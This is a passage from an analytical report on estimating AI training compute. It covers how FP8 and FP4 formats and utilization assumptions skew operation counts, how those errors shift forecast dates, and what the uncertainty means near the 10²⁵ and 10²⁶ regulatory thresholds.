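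Suppose a format's peak is *g* times the BF16 peak, but the format trains the model only *s* times as fast as BF16 does. An estimate that uses the BF16 peak and the MFU the run would reach in BF16 gives 1/*s* of the true operation count. Applying the same MFU to the format's own peak gives *g*/*s* times the true count. The table shows these ratios of estimated to true operations for paired results from earlier sections, where 1.00 is correct.

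| Model and chip | Format | *g* | *s* | Estimate from BF16 peak | Estimate from format's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, H100 | FP8 | 2 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1.77 |
| Hu's 8B model, GB200, Transformer Engine | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 2.72 |
| Hu's 8B model, GB200, fused kernels | MXFP4 | 4 | 2.01 | 0.50 | 1.99 |
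| Nvidia's MoE hybrid, GB200 | Mixed, with NVFP4 | 4 | about 1 | about 1.00 | about 4.00 |

The BF16 method is closer when *s* is less than the square root of *g*, which is 1.41 for FP8 and 2 for FP4 on a GB200. In most of these results, *s* is below that limit. A forecaster who doesn't know the format is therefore usually safer using the BF16 peak, although the estimate tends to be low for a well-tuned run in FP8 or FP4. Neither method accounts for the type of model, so an assumed utilization of 40% would still be too high for an MoE run like Beam.

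Forecasts of electricity demand also depend on the speedup from smaller number formats. Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, assuming that 8-bit training is about twice as power-efficient as 16-bit. If 8-bit training is only 1.5 times as fast at the same power, the run would need 8 gigawatts.

### How errors in compute shift dates

If training compute grows by a factor *G* each year and a forecaster overestimates it by a factor *E*, the forecast date is too early by

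$$\text{shift in years} = \frac{\ln E}{\ln G}$$

For a twofold error and 5-fold growth, that is 0.43 years, or about five months. The table also shows the effect of MFU falling by 10% each year while the other factors grow as before.

| Yearly growth | Shift from a twofold error | Growth if MFU falls 10% a year | Delay of a milestone four years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9.1 months | 2.25-fold | 6.2 months |
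| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 3.6-fold | 3.9 months |
| 4.5-fold | 5.5 months | 4.05-fold | 3.6 months |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 4.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 5.4-fold | 3.0 months |

The first row uses Epoch AI's growth rate for the computing power of newly sold chips. Training compute cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely, so its growth may approach a rate like this. If growth slows as Lifland and Kokotajlo expect, the same error in utilization would shift the forecast by more time.

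A one-time error in estimated utilization shifts every later milestone by the same amount, while a steady decline in utilization adds to the delay each year. If MFU started at 40% and fell by a tenth each year, it would be 26% after four years.

Forecasters who extend the past trend in training operations also assume, perhaps without noticing, that utilization will keep changing at its past rate. If utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 per year, as Epoch's small sample suggests, that rise is included in the 5-fold annual growth in training operations. If utilization merely stopped rising, growth would slow to 4.5-fold a year, and a milestone forecast to be four years away would arrive three months late. If utilization instead fell by 10% a year, growth would slow to 4.1-fold and the delay would be nearly seven months.

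A falling MFU doesn't always slow the growth of training compute. Suppose a developer moves from BF16 at 40% of peak to FP8 at 30% over four years. MFU falls by about 7% a year, but the switch raises peak throughput by 19% a year, so delivered throughput rises by 11% a year. The delays in the table apply only if the forecaster's growth rate already includes the higher peak. A forecaster who keeps the BF16 peak but uses an MFU measured against the FP8 peak underestimates the run's compute by half.

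### How fast formats spread

The right peak throughput for a forecast depends on which number format developers will use. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) finds that about half of models used FP16 or BF16 around three years after each format appeared, and that each became the default within five years. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be standard by about 2028, and 4-bit formats might follow later.

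The largest runs may switch to lower-precision formats sooner. Epoch AI could identify the training format for only 272 of 837 notable models, and many recent high-profile models are missing because their developers disclosed too little. Early adopters tended to be near or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. But a large developer can choose to wait. DeepSeek used FP8 in 2024 and Nvidia has since used FP4 for whole pre-training runs, but Reflection trained Beam mostly in BF16 on chips that support both FP8 and FP4.

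During such a transition, assuming a single format for the whole industry is a poor choice. Suppose a chip peaks at 1,000 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 2,000 in FP8, and training runs reach 40% of the BF16 peak but only 30% of the FP8 peak. If half the chips train in each format, they deliver an average of 500 TFLOP/s. Assuming that every run uses BF16 gives 400 TFLOP/s, which is 20% too low. Assuming that every run uses FP8 and reaches 40% of peak gives 800 TFLOP/s, which is 60% too high.

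### Tracking utilization instead of peak

Forecasters could avoid some of these problems by tracking utilization or delivered throughput instead of peak throughput. A trend line of peak throughput leaves out gains from better software or layout, such as the 70% gain Nvidia got on B200s by regrouping the experts of GPT-OSS 120B.

The case becomes stronger as chip designs diverge. Some accelerators keep model weights in memory on the processor itself, so their speed can't be estimated from HBM bandwidth. Others build the operations of a transformer directly into the circuit, and an operation on these chips may not correspond to an operation on a GPU. A forecaster could therefore model each kind of chip separately and track the bottlenecks in its design, manufacturing and deployment.

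Some forecasters already use measures other than peak throughput for inference. Dean uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many copies of a model a company can run. A hypothetical 2027 inference chip equals 200 H100s by memory bandwidth but 100 by arithmetic throughput. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also considers memory and communication between chips.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this kind of index and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit peak throughput grew 2.6-fold, so peak throughput understated that growth. The result doesn't apply directly to pre-training, which uses memory differently, but it is relevant to reinforcement learning, where generating text takes most of the GPU time.

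Utilization is harder for forecasters to observe than peak throughput. Nvidia publishes a chip's peak before shipping it, while MFU depends on the model and on software that may not have been written yet. The leading closed labs rarely disclose their MFU. Even if they did, a forecast for 2028 would have to assume a value, and measurements on today's chips can only narrow the range.

One reply is that the error matters little because the supply of chips is growing so quickly. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 40-fold by the end of 2027, and Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, capacity doubles in seven months, which is enough to offset a twofold error. A factor of two also makes little difference to a forecast of whether training compute will be ten or a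 thousand times larger in several years.

However, those growth rates are based on peak throughput, so they include faster chips as well as more of them. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the number of chips in a training run grew only 1.69-fold per year, and making up for a twofold error at that rate would take 16 months. The reply is also weaker for near-term forecasts, because five months is a large share of the time left before an event forecast for 2027.

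Utilization can also be more uncertain than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Both ends of that interval are within 30% of the central estimate. If utilization could be anywhere from 20% to 40% of peak, the number of operations in a run of a given length on those chips would be uncertain by a factor of two.

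### Estimates near legal thresholds

Some AI rules apply to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting requirements above 10²⁶.

Training a given model on the same tokens takes the same number of operations in BF16 or FP8, and only the time differs. A developer can therefore calculate the operations from the model's size and data without knowing MFU, but a regulator or researcher who has only the number of chips and the length of the run needs an estimate of MFU.

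For example, suppose an outsider learns that a developer used 30,000 H100s for 90 days of uninterrupted training.

| Assumed format and MFU | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 at 40% | 0.92 × 10²⁶ | No |
| FP8 at 40% | 1.85 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| FP8 at 30% | 1.39 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| FP8 at 20% | 0.92 × 10²⁶ | No |

All four assumptions are plausible without further information. The uncertainty matters less for runs far from the 10²⁶ line. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so even a threefold overestimate would leave it above the line. Epoch AI's database labels an estimate "Confident" if the 90% interval is within a factor of three either way. Such an estimate cannot establish which side of the line a run falls on if the run is estimated at between about 0.33 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶.

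More runs will soon be in that range. Epoch AI identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It projected around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

A threshold also needs a rule for whether to count repeated operations. A run with 0.8 × 10²⁶ useful operations executes about 1.07 × 10²⁶ if it recomputes its entire forward pass, so it exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ only if the recomputed operations count.

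Reinforcement learning creates a larger gap. Beam's reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500 GB300s, but only about a fifth or a sixth of them were training the model while the rest generated text. An outsider who assumed an MFU of 40% for all the GPUs would get 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the training GPUs matched Beam's steady pre-training speed, they did roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which together with pre-training would leave the model well below the threshold. Whether such a model exceeds the threshold depends on whether the law counts generating the text as part of training.
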